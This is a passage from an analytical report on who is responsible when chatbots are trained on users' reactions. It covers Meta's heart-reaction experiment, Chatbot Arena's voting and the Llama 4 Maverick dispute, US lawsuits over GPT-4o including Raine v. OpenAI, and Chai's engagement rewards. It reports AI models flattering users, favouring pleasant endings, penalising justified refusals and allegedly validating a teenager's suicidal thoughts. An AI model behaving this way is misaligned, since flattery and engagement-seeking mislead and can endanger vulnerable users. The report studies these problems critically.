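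Users also didn't ask for much of what the model learned. Someone who gives a heart to a friendly goodbye is probably being friendly in return, not asking the chatbot to say goodbye to people who have just said hello. The reward model favoured such goodbyes anyway, and the researchers were in a position to notice. They knew that it penalised justified refusals and judged facts poorly, but they still trained with it, using other rewards as a safeguard. In Porter and colleagues' terms, the users contributed to the outcome but lacked the knowledge and control that blame requires. Meta's researchers had considerably more of both, but they also tested for side effects and published what they found, so it is less clear how much blame they deserve.

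### Release and consent

Han and colleagues think the moderate version strikes "a healthy balance", but they don't say whether Meta released it or either of the others. Meta tested all three versions on real users, including the one whose replies sometimes included a goodbye for no reason.

Hearts can also affect whether a version launches, even if they have no weight in training. The researchers suggest blocking any new version that the reward model predicts will earn fewer hearts. They say this should be done only alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score mostly reflects positive tone. Without those checks, a version could be blocked because it correctly refused more requests.

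The paper also leaves out what users were told. It says that an internal review board judged the study minimal risk and that the researchers analysed de-identified conversations under Meta's terms of service. Meta's general notices mentioned training. In November 2024, Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* quoted the company as saying it could train on "your interactions with AI features". Its examples were messages, questions and image requests, but not emoji reactions. Users outside Brazil and Europe could not opt out, although Meta said it would not use deleted conversations for future training.

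Later notices referred to feedback more directly. In a notice about chats with businesses, updated in July 2025, Meta warned that it might use people's "feedback and messages" to improve its AI. In December, Facebook revised its privacy policy to expressly include feedback given to AI in the information it collects, as Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A careful reader could learn from these notices that a reaction may be useful to Meta, but not that a heart on one answer could make the chatbot more effusive with other people. Users would need to know this to share responsibility for that effect.

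### A later paper from Meta

Nie and colleagues were more sceptical of users' reactions. They trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, but used only two, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. They used these to help select example answers for training, but they advise against rewarding them directly in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and Nie and colleagues compare the resulting problem to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. Users also often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question, so rewarding it favours long answers over questions.

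The paper shows that Meta researchers independently found the same weakness, a reward for pleasant endings, in a different reaction. It isn't Meta's assessment of the heart experiment, since it concerns a different product and covers versions released up to April 2025, before Han and colleagues published. It also doesn't show whether Meta AI still learns from hearts.

For their main reward, Nie and colleagues went back to trained raters. They wanted people to use the characters more often and for longer, so they asked the raters which of two answers was more engaging. In one-week A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. Using raters gave Meta more control over data quality than hearts would have, but the raters had no more say than the users in whether engagement was the right goal.

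## Chatbot Arena: public votes that developers use

Chatbot Arena collects votes on models that other organisations train, whereas OpenAI and Meta each collected people's reactions and trained the model. Visitors to the website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and a company has run it since 2025, first as LMArena and now as Arena. The company gives visitors free access to the models, but it doesn't deploy the products that developers later improve with the help of the votes.

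LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (January 2026) reported 50 million votes and more than 400 new model evaluations since May 2025. A good ranking is also worth a lot of money. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores.

### From votes to a ranking

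Arena scores each model with the Bradley-Terry formula, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Beating a strong model raises the score more than beating a weak one. The scores resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52% of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

Visitors can also call a tie or reject both answers. They see the models' names only after voting, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be ranked. Arena applies "style control", a correction meant to separate the effect of an answer's style from that of its content.

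The voters are not a representative sample of the public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note that voters lean towards software developers. One published set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

### What voters are told

Arena's voters learn more about the effect of their choices than ChatGPT users do. Arena explains in its FAQ that developers test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and that voters can influence which ones go further. In an earlier statement, LMArena told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers trained their models, and that they shouldn't feel any pressure to vote if they were unsure. But Arena doesn't define what makes an answer better, and a voter can't tell whether a particular vote will help train a model,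 help a developer choose between versions or only move a model up the ranking.

Arena's statements about privacy are less consistent. In the FAQ, Arena promises to share only "de-identified" data with developers. Under its *Privacy Policy*, however, Arena may give them prompts, votes and "other personal information" to improve their products, and it does not necessarily control how they use it. The two texts may describe different things, since a prompt goes straight to the models and can contain anything a visitor types. Someone who read only the FAQ would still underestimate what developers can receive. LMArena went further in an earlier version of the *FAQ*, promising never to share any personal information.

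### What developers receive and pay for

A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues report that developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

The terms for sharing votes and conversations have changed. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, offered developers early access to data about their own models, but only data that it would later publish. Under the current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models, after removing personal and sensitive data. It publishes "portions" of its data and no longer promises to publish everything it gives developers.

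Arena has sold evaluations to developers and other businesses since September 2025. The service includes representative samples of the feedback, according to LMArena's *New Product*. It was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in December, although customers pay for what they use and may not return. Chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply developers with paid raters, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo reports in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

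So Arena sells what its voters provide without pay. The company considers unpaid voting a strength, because people who vote out of interest have no financial reason to rush. Voters also get free use of the models. But Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use its evaluations, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*. This gives outsiders a good reason to want to check the ranking, though it doesn't prove favouritism. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposes that Arena release all its data, which would also remove the advantage of developers that now receive more of it than others.

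### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Maverick, a model in its Llama 4 family. The version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on the site in the weeks before the release. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed developer that tested 27 versions and then took second place with the one it made public.

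After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged this and that the ordinary version did significantly worse.

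The votes may have been accurate, since people probably did prefer the experimental version's answers, but anyone who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model. Voters could not have known this and had no part in it. Meta knew which version it had submitted and which one it was releasing, so it bears most of the responsibility for the confusion. Arena said that Meta had misread its policy, but it also changed the policy, which suggests that the old one was too easy to misread.

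The episode also differs from the GPT-4o update, in which OpenAI released a model that users' reactions had made worse. Meta tuned one model to please voters but released a different one, so the ranking misled people about Maverick without necessarily making the released model more sycophantic.

### Private tests and discarded scores

Singh and colleagues published their study later that month, using combined records of two million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than commercial rivals. Others work at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions.

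"The Leaderboard Illusion" first criticizes private testing. It reports that Meta tested 27 unreleased versions of its models between January and March 2025 and Google tested ten, but it found none from a university. A developer could see how each version scored, release the best one and keep the other scores secret. Every score contains some random error, so the highest of many scores is usually partly the result of luck.

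To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They did not tell Arena that the copies were the same, and they used only two to take up less of voters' time. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap and the difference is just noise. The difference is noise, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from it.

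LMArena's stronger reply was that the advantage fades, because a model collects new votes once it is public and the earlier selection doesn't affect them. The company estimated that the best of 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less as more votes came in. That 11-point gain is close to what chance alone would produce among 50 equally good versions.

Singh and colleagues' own estimates are much higher and hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Both estimates come from simulations, and LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. The best of ten scores drawn from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 15 points if the standard deviation is 10 and about 100 if it is 65. So the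 simulations show that selection raises scores, but they don't establish the size of the gain.

Luck is only part of the benefit of testing several versions. When Cohere submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. LMArena sees nothing wrong with helping a developer find the version that people like best. But a developer that can test 27 versions is more likely to find a popular one than a developer that tests one, so it matters whether all developers have the same opportunity to test.

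LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions of a model as the site had room for, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions. Presumably the earlier policy had not made this clear, and smaller developers may not have known to ask.

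### Unequal access to data

The second charge is that a few companies received much more data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received a combined 29.7%. Companies also receive more data when they test more versions. When Cohere went from testing one version to testing three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

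LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%. The company also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors want to use them. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it still gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

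To measure how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained a small Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The Cohere model won 23.5% of the time with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena supplied 30% of the examples, and 49.9% when it supplied 70%. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, it did slightly worse with Arena data than without.

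LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human judges, so the result is not evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues answer that rankings on the two have a correlation of 98.6%. That figure is for existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The researchers also trained on example answers, not on the votes, so the experiment is better evidence of the value of the conversations than of the value of people's choices. It shows that a developer with access to Arena data can make a model much better at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask without making it better in general.

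Whether developers can prepare for the test depends partly on how often prompts recur. LMArena has said that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, and concluded that no model can predict which prompts it will get. Singh and colleagues found that removing exact and near duplicates cut the prompts Cohere received by 20% on average. These figures imply fairly similar rates of repetition, and if between a fifth and a third of prompts are repeats, preparation can help.

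Some of Arena's other critics have a commercial interest in finding fault with it. Scale AI, which sells the work of paid raters, launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) contrasts Scale's contributors, from more than 100 countries, with the tech enthusiasts who use other platforms. The point about enthusiasts agrees with Singh and colleagues' findings, but Scale benefits if developers believe it. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, had no obvious commercial motive for his doubts. He became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model he had found disappointing took first place by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

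### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table sets them beside Arena's current rules.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers get the results of private tests, and only released models appear in the ranking |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several versions, as far as capacity allows |
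| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | Arena decides which models to retire, with no equal shares |
| Show most often the models whose scores are least certain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully adopted only the last of these. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had practically disappeared from the site, while Arena listed 47 as retired.

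In a change of its own, Chatbot Arena now marks a score as preliminary if a developer tested the model anonymously before release, and removes the label once enough new votes have come in. When it replied to the study, it planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough.

Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. To get a score for a model that is on Arena before its release, a developer must confirm in writing that it intends to release that same model. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the released one turns out to be different. An April 2026 version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt for a public model on the site, which could have made the model behave differently there than elsewhere.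 The current text no longer mentions this option.

These rules make the ranking more trustworthy, but they don't make developers less likely to train models to please voters. A developer can tune a model for votes, release it unchanged, and still comply with all of the rules.

### Dishonest votes

A voter could support a model for money or out of loyalty to its developer, regardless of the quality of its answers. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* prohibits "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", any payment for votes, automated access, and more than one account per person. Arena also hides the models' names, which makes favouritism harder, and publishes some of the data, which lets outsiders look for unusual patterns.

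Dishonest votes affect a model's score less when it has more honest ones. Suppose a model has 1,000 honest votes and wins half of them against opponents of equal strength. Adding 50 dishonest votes in its favor raises its share of wins to 52.4%, which is worth about 17 points. In Cohere's test with identical copies, four models fell within a gap of that size. If the model already has 20,000 honest votes, the same 50 dishonest ones add less than one point. A newly listed model's score is therefore the most exposed, and Arena can protect it by waiting for more votes before ranking the model.

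A voter who sincerely prefers a flattering or mistaken answer has done what Arena asked and is not to blame. Someone who clicks at random is a little careless, but Arena invites people to vote as often as they like and doesn't test their judgement, so it has to expect some random votes. A person who knowingly casts false votes meets the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out, because that person controls the vote, knows it is false and has agreed not to cast it.

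A dishonest voter is responsible for distorting the ranking, since that is the purpose of the act, and so is anyone who organised or paid for the votes. It is less clear whether the voter is also to blame if a developer later trains on the data and its model gives someone bad advice, which the voter might not have foreseen. But Arena does tell voters that they influence how models develop, so they can't claim to have thought their votes had no effect beyond the site. Although a single false vote changes almost nothing, people who join an organised campaign know that others are doing the same, so the small effect of each vote doesn't excuse them.

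Arena foresees manipulation, since it has a rule against it. But a rule alone is a weak safeguard when only Arena can see all the votes and the accounts behind them. Arena ought to look for suspicious voting, correct the affected scores and tell developers that have already received the data. In its terms, it reserves the right to investigate content and use of the service but accepts no obligation to do so. This may protect Arena in court, but it doesn't remove the moral duty, particularly now that the company sells evaluations based on the votes.

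A developer that trains on the votes has a duty of its own. It can ask how Arena screens them and check whether leaving out doubtful votes changes which answers its reward model scores higher. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters reversed many majority verdicts on harm, so leaving out doubtful votes could well change the scores. If a developer skips this check and the model turns out badly, it can't put all the blame on dishonest voters.

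### Voters, Arena and developers

Honest votes also carry a risk. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes made a language model's wrong answers more convincing. This required only that people vote for the answers they found better.

Unlike most ChatGPT users, Chatbot Arena voters knew that developers might learn from their choices. This makes them only slightly more responsible, because they had no say in how anyone would use the votes and could not have detected errors that paid evaluators missed.

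Arena has more influence than any voter because it decides what to ask, how often each model appears, how to calculate the scores and which data to share. It also encourages developers to use the results, and has called it "a positive thing" if its tests and data help them optimise for people's preferences. Because Arena recommends this use, it should tell developers about the known risks. It is well placed to do so, since it has begun to measure factual accuracy and in October 2026 released an index of how AI departs from human values.

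Arena doesn't choose the other reward signals a developer uses or their weights, and it can't stop a release. It is directly responsible if its ranking misleads people, and for what it tells voters about their data. Its responsibility for a finished model's behaviour is mostly limited to warning developers and correcting faulty data.

The developer can decide not to optimise for votes, or to combine them with checks for accuracy and flattery. It is also usually the only party that knows whether it used the votes. Competition makes it harder not to optimise for them, because a rival that does may rank higher and win customers as a result. That pressure is a reason for Arena to reward something better than popularity, but it doesn't excuse a developer that releases a model it has reason to think is misleading.

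## The American lawsuits over chatbot behaviour

Since October 2024, families, users and state governments in the United States have sued chatbot companies over deaths, breakdowns and other harm they blame on a chatbot's answers. Most of the cases concern GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to it for being too flattering. Almost everything in the lawsuits is still an allegation. The rulings described here decided which claims could go ahead and in which court, and none found a company liable.

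### The main legal claims

A claim of defective design usually falls under strict liability, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. California has two tests, and the parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI*, the main case here, rely on both. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design.

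Under the consumer expectations test, only the product's behaviour matters, so a jury could find a flattering chatbot defective without learning how the developer trained it. Under the risk-utility test, the jury can compare the chatbot with other designs, such as a model trained with less weight on users' ratings.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. The studies of sycophancy published in 2023 and 2024 could matter to such a claim because they described the risk before many of the conversations in these cases took place. A negligence claim concerns whether the company took reasonable care in its design, testing or warnings.

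A claim of deceptive practice generally requires a statement or omission by the company that is likely to mislead consumers, so a state may be able to win without tracing a particular person's injury to a particular answer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He later confided in it about suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), on 26 August. They allege that the chatbot validated his thoughts, gave him dangerous information and drew him away from his family.

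The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* is largely about OpenAI's rules for its models. The Raines allege that from 2022 the company's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the model should offer crisis resources but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and moved it to a section about taking extra care. The Raines believe OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged.

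The documents the Raines quote support this only in part. The 2022 guideline covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of it. They also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. But his condition was worsening over the same months, so the timing doesn't show that the February change caused the increase.

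A new rule also does not change a model by itself. OpenAI's April 2025 update was sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. The Raines would therefore still need evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow the new wording, or gave it the rule in some other way.

They also accuse Sam Altman of bringing forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement, and of overruling staff who wanted more time for safety tests. They infer from figures OpenAI published later that the company had tested the model on self-harm almost entirely with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on that test but 73.5% when OpenAI used longer exchanges. If the inference is right, the original test did not cover the kind of conversation Adam was having.

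### Sycophancy and training on users

The Raines allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter and validate users so that they would trust it, disclose more and keep talking. They list this alongside the model's memory for personal details, its human-like expressions of empathy and its constant availability. But they don't allege how the model learned to flatter users. They don't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers or paid raters when they describe these features or when they argue that the design caused Adam's death.

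The plaintiffs come closest to this report's subject in the orders they request. They want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors without appropriate safeguards, and to introduce auditable controls on where its data comes from. They treat a user's contribution to training as something the company took, which gives little reason to hold the user responsible for the result.

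As evidence of sycophancy, the Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this about the April update, which it began to release 13 days after Adam died, so the admission is weak evidence about the version he used. Altman's criticism of GPT-4o is more relevant because, according to the New York Times, it also applied to the March version, which Adam presumably used in his last weeks. But Altman didn't connect the flattery with users' ratings in that remark.

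### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that, if anything could be called the cause, his own misuse or unauthorised use of the product had at least contributed. Its terms of use required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company added that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it.

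In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so unusual that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and only if it was the sole cause of the harm. Even if a claimant's misuse was foreseeable, a jury can reduce the compensation by dividing fault between the parties. The Raines deny any misuse.

OpenAI could hardly call this use unforeseeable, because it had prohibited it and had written rules for conversations about suicide. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded this user's age and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI kept providing the service to someone whose messages showed that he was at risk.

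The argument about referrals to help is stronger, since it bears both on whether OpenAI took care and on whether a different design would have prevented the death. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also outlined improvements it hoped to make, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

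OpenAI has used a different defence in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence concerns what the company knew about one user, so it would not answer a claim that OpenAI should have foreseen how its training would affect users in general.

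### The other suits over GPT-4o

On 3 February 2026, a Superior Court of California judge in San Francisco grouped the Raines' case with 11 others (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The judge halted all 12 cases until the courts assigned one judge to coordinate them. He set no trial date and did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed anyone. In October, the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which Tech Justice Law expected to be added to the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

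The claimants who asked for the grouping make much the same allegations as the Raines. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to foster dependency, testing it too little and failing to warn users. Several lost a relative, while the claimants in *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025) and *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025) had used the chatbot themselves. A later suit, *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users hooked through sycophantic conversations.

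Some cases involve harm to another person. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate proceed separately from the mother's case in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged harm to others may be a separate question from whether it encouraged self-harm, and he did not decide either one.

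*Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which means letting someone have a dangerous thing despite having reason to expect that they will misuse it. Under such a claim, both the user and the company can be at fault. The company can't avoid liability just by pointing to the user's misuse, because the claim is that the company should have expected it.

### Florida and eight other states

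Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), the state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous. The state is suing under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and for public nuisance, a claim of harm to the public at large. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) also lists product liability and negligence claims.

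Florida's lawyers discuss training in more detail than the Raines do. They mention that human trainers helped to teach the model, but don't accuse the trainers of anything. They also allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to learn from users' conversations by default, so that it would imitate people better and increase the company's value. These allegations concern what users type, not how they rate or compare answers. Florida holds Altman personally responsible for choosing which features went into production.

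On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so these are not eight independent investigations. The states again mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. The Idaho attorney general's office describes ChatGPT as "designed to be overly agreeable" in a news release quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*.

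The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models until more safeguards exist. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The same article adds that the allegations may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. That could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, but not whether the company's earlier statements were true.

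A state could prove deception by comparing OpenAI's public statements with its internal test results, without having to show whether the model's flattery came from paid raters, users' ratings or something else. This makes the claim easier to prove, but a state could win without anyone establishing what users' feedback did to the model.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

OpenAI trains ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so the suits against it alone can't show how a court would divide responsibility between a deployer and its supplier. An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, raised that question. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used chatbots on Character.AI. The defendants were the company that ran the service, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of contributing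 technology to it. In a filing reproduced with the Superior Court of California's order, her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, because Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. For these rulings Conway assumed that the allegations were true, and Garcia had not yet had to prove them.

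In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. The case ended without a finding that either company had caused the death or a jury decision on how to divide responsibility between them. The 2025 ruling still suggests that a company that supplies the underlying model can't assume it is safe from such a suit. A company that supplies only votes or ratings, as Arena does, is further removed from the finished product, and the judge had no reason to consider that kind of company.

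### Who is sued and who is left out

The Raines sued OpenAI's companies, Altman, ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. The claimant in *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) did the same. The table compares these two suits with others whose defendants are known in detail.

| Suit | Companies | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Three OpenAI companies | Altman, unnamed employees and investors |
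| *Winters v. OpenAI* | Three OpenAI companies | Altman, unnamed employees and investors |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* and *Irwin v. OpenAI* | Three OpenAI companies | Altman |
| *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* | Four OpenAI companies | Altman |
| Florida Attorney General | Five OpenAI companies | Altman |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Character Technologies, Google | Shazeer and De Freitas |

West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Another suit also accuses Microsoft of helping to rush ChatGPT to market without adequate safeguards, Redmond reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026).

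None of the suits in the table names raters, the firms that recruit them or users who rated answers. The Raines describe the unnamed employees they are suing as executives, officers, managers and engineers who helped to cut safety testing short or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. That description would not cover a contractor paid to compare answers.

In the defences described here, OpenAI doesn't blame raters or other users' feedback either. In the Raines' case, it blamed the person using ChatGPT. It would gain little by blaming the people whose reactions shaped the model, because that would draw attention to its decision to train on those reactions. It had also already publicly accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback.

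Raters and users are not defendants in these suits, but they may still bear some moral responsibility. Claimants sue parties they can identify, whose conduct they might be able to prove, and who can pay compensation. A user who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer months earlier meets none of these conditions.

### Proving that a training signal caused an answer

A claimant who blamed an answer on training with users' feedback would have to trace the effect of that training through the reward signals, and the weight given to each, to the version of the model that gave the answer. The answer would also have depended on the user's messages, the model's memory of earlier chats, its system prompt and chance. The claimant would then have to show that the answer contributed to the harm.

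Evidence that feedback made a model worse may not be enough to win a lawsuit. Suppose a certain message gets a harmful reply 4% of the time from a model trained without users' ratings, and 5% of the time from the same model trained with them. About four of every five harmful replies from the second model would have occurred anyway, so the ratings account for only 20% of them. Claimants in civil cases normally have to show that the harm was more likely than not caused by what they are suing over, and 20% would fall short. If the ratings had raised the rate from 2% to 5%, they would account for 60% of the harmful replies, and the claimant could meet the standard.

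Long conversations complicate the argument. Suppose a user sends 300 messages, and the ratings raise the chance of a harmful reply to each one from 1% to 2%. The chance of at least one harmful reply then rises from about 95% to 99.8%. The company could argue that the user would almost certainly have received one without the ratings. The claimant could respond that the ratings doubled the expected number of harmful replies from three to six, and that the repetition caused the harm. Real conversations are harder to analyse, because each reply affects what comes next.

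OpenAI could estimate such rates better than anyone else. If it kept the old version of the model, the conversation and the settings, it could run the same messages through that version many times and compare the results with those of a version trained without users' ratings, much as Meta did with hearts. Without the original training data and settings, OpenAI could produce only a rough substitute for the version trained without ratings.

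Other internal records, such as test results for each version, the weights of the reward signals, A/B test results and staff discussions of sycophancy, would help to show what the company knew. A message warning that a model was too flattering would be good evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it wouldn't show that users' ratings had caused the flattery. Moderation records could show what OpenAI's systems had detected about a particular person, which matters for the company's duties as a deployer however it trained the model.

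On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, demanding records on how the company keeps users engaged and details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, as Harvey reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

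The Raines may not need any evidence about users' ratings. They blame the design of GPT-4o as a whole, so they have to prove that the design was a substantial factor in their son's death, regardless of which training signals produced it. OpenAI could lose the case without the court deciding whether users' feedback was to blame. If the parties settle before trial, as they did in *Garcia*, the records that could show whether it was may never become public.

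## European law when a company retrains a model on its users' reactions

*Garcia* ended in a settlement, so no court decided how the company behind a chatbot and the supplier of its technology should share responsibility. The problem is harder if the company has also retrained the supplier's model on its own users' reactions. European Union law deals with this through the AI Act, which gives companies duties they must meet whether or not anyone is harmed, and a new directive on defective products, which determines who must compensate people who are harmed. Both are recent, so lawyers mostly have to rely on the wording, without court decisions on chatbots.

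### Chai and Cursor

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to make the bots more engaging. Chai started with another developer's open model, GPT-J 6B, and trained it further on novels. It then trained reward models on signs that a user liked an answer: replying to it, not asking for a new one, or giving it a high rating out of four stars. Each sign is a reaction to a single answer, and only the stars are a deliberate rating.

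For each message, the chatbot wrote several answers, usually four, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. Chai planned to use the reactions to change the chatbot model itself but hadn't yet done so, though customers' behaviour already helped determine what later customers read. In a 30-day test on new users, Chai compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new answer | Users retained at day 30 |
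|---|---|---|---|
| The user replies | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
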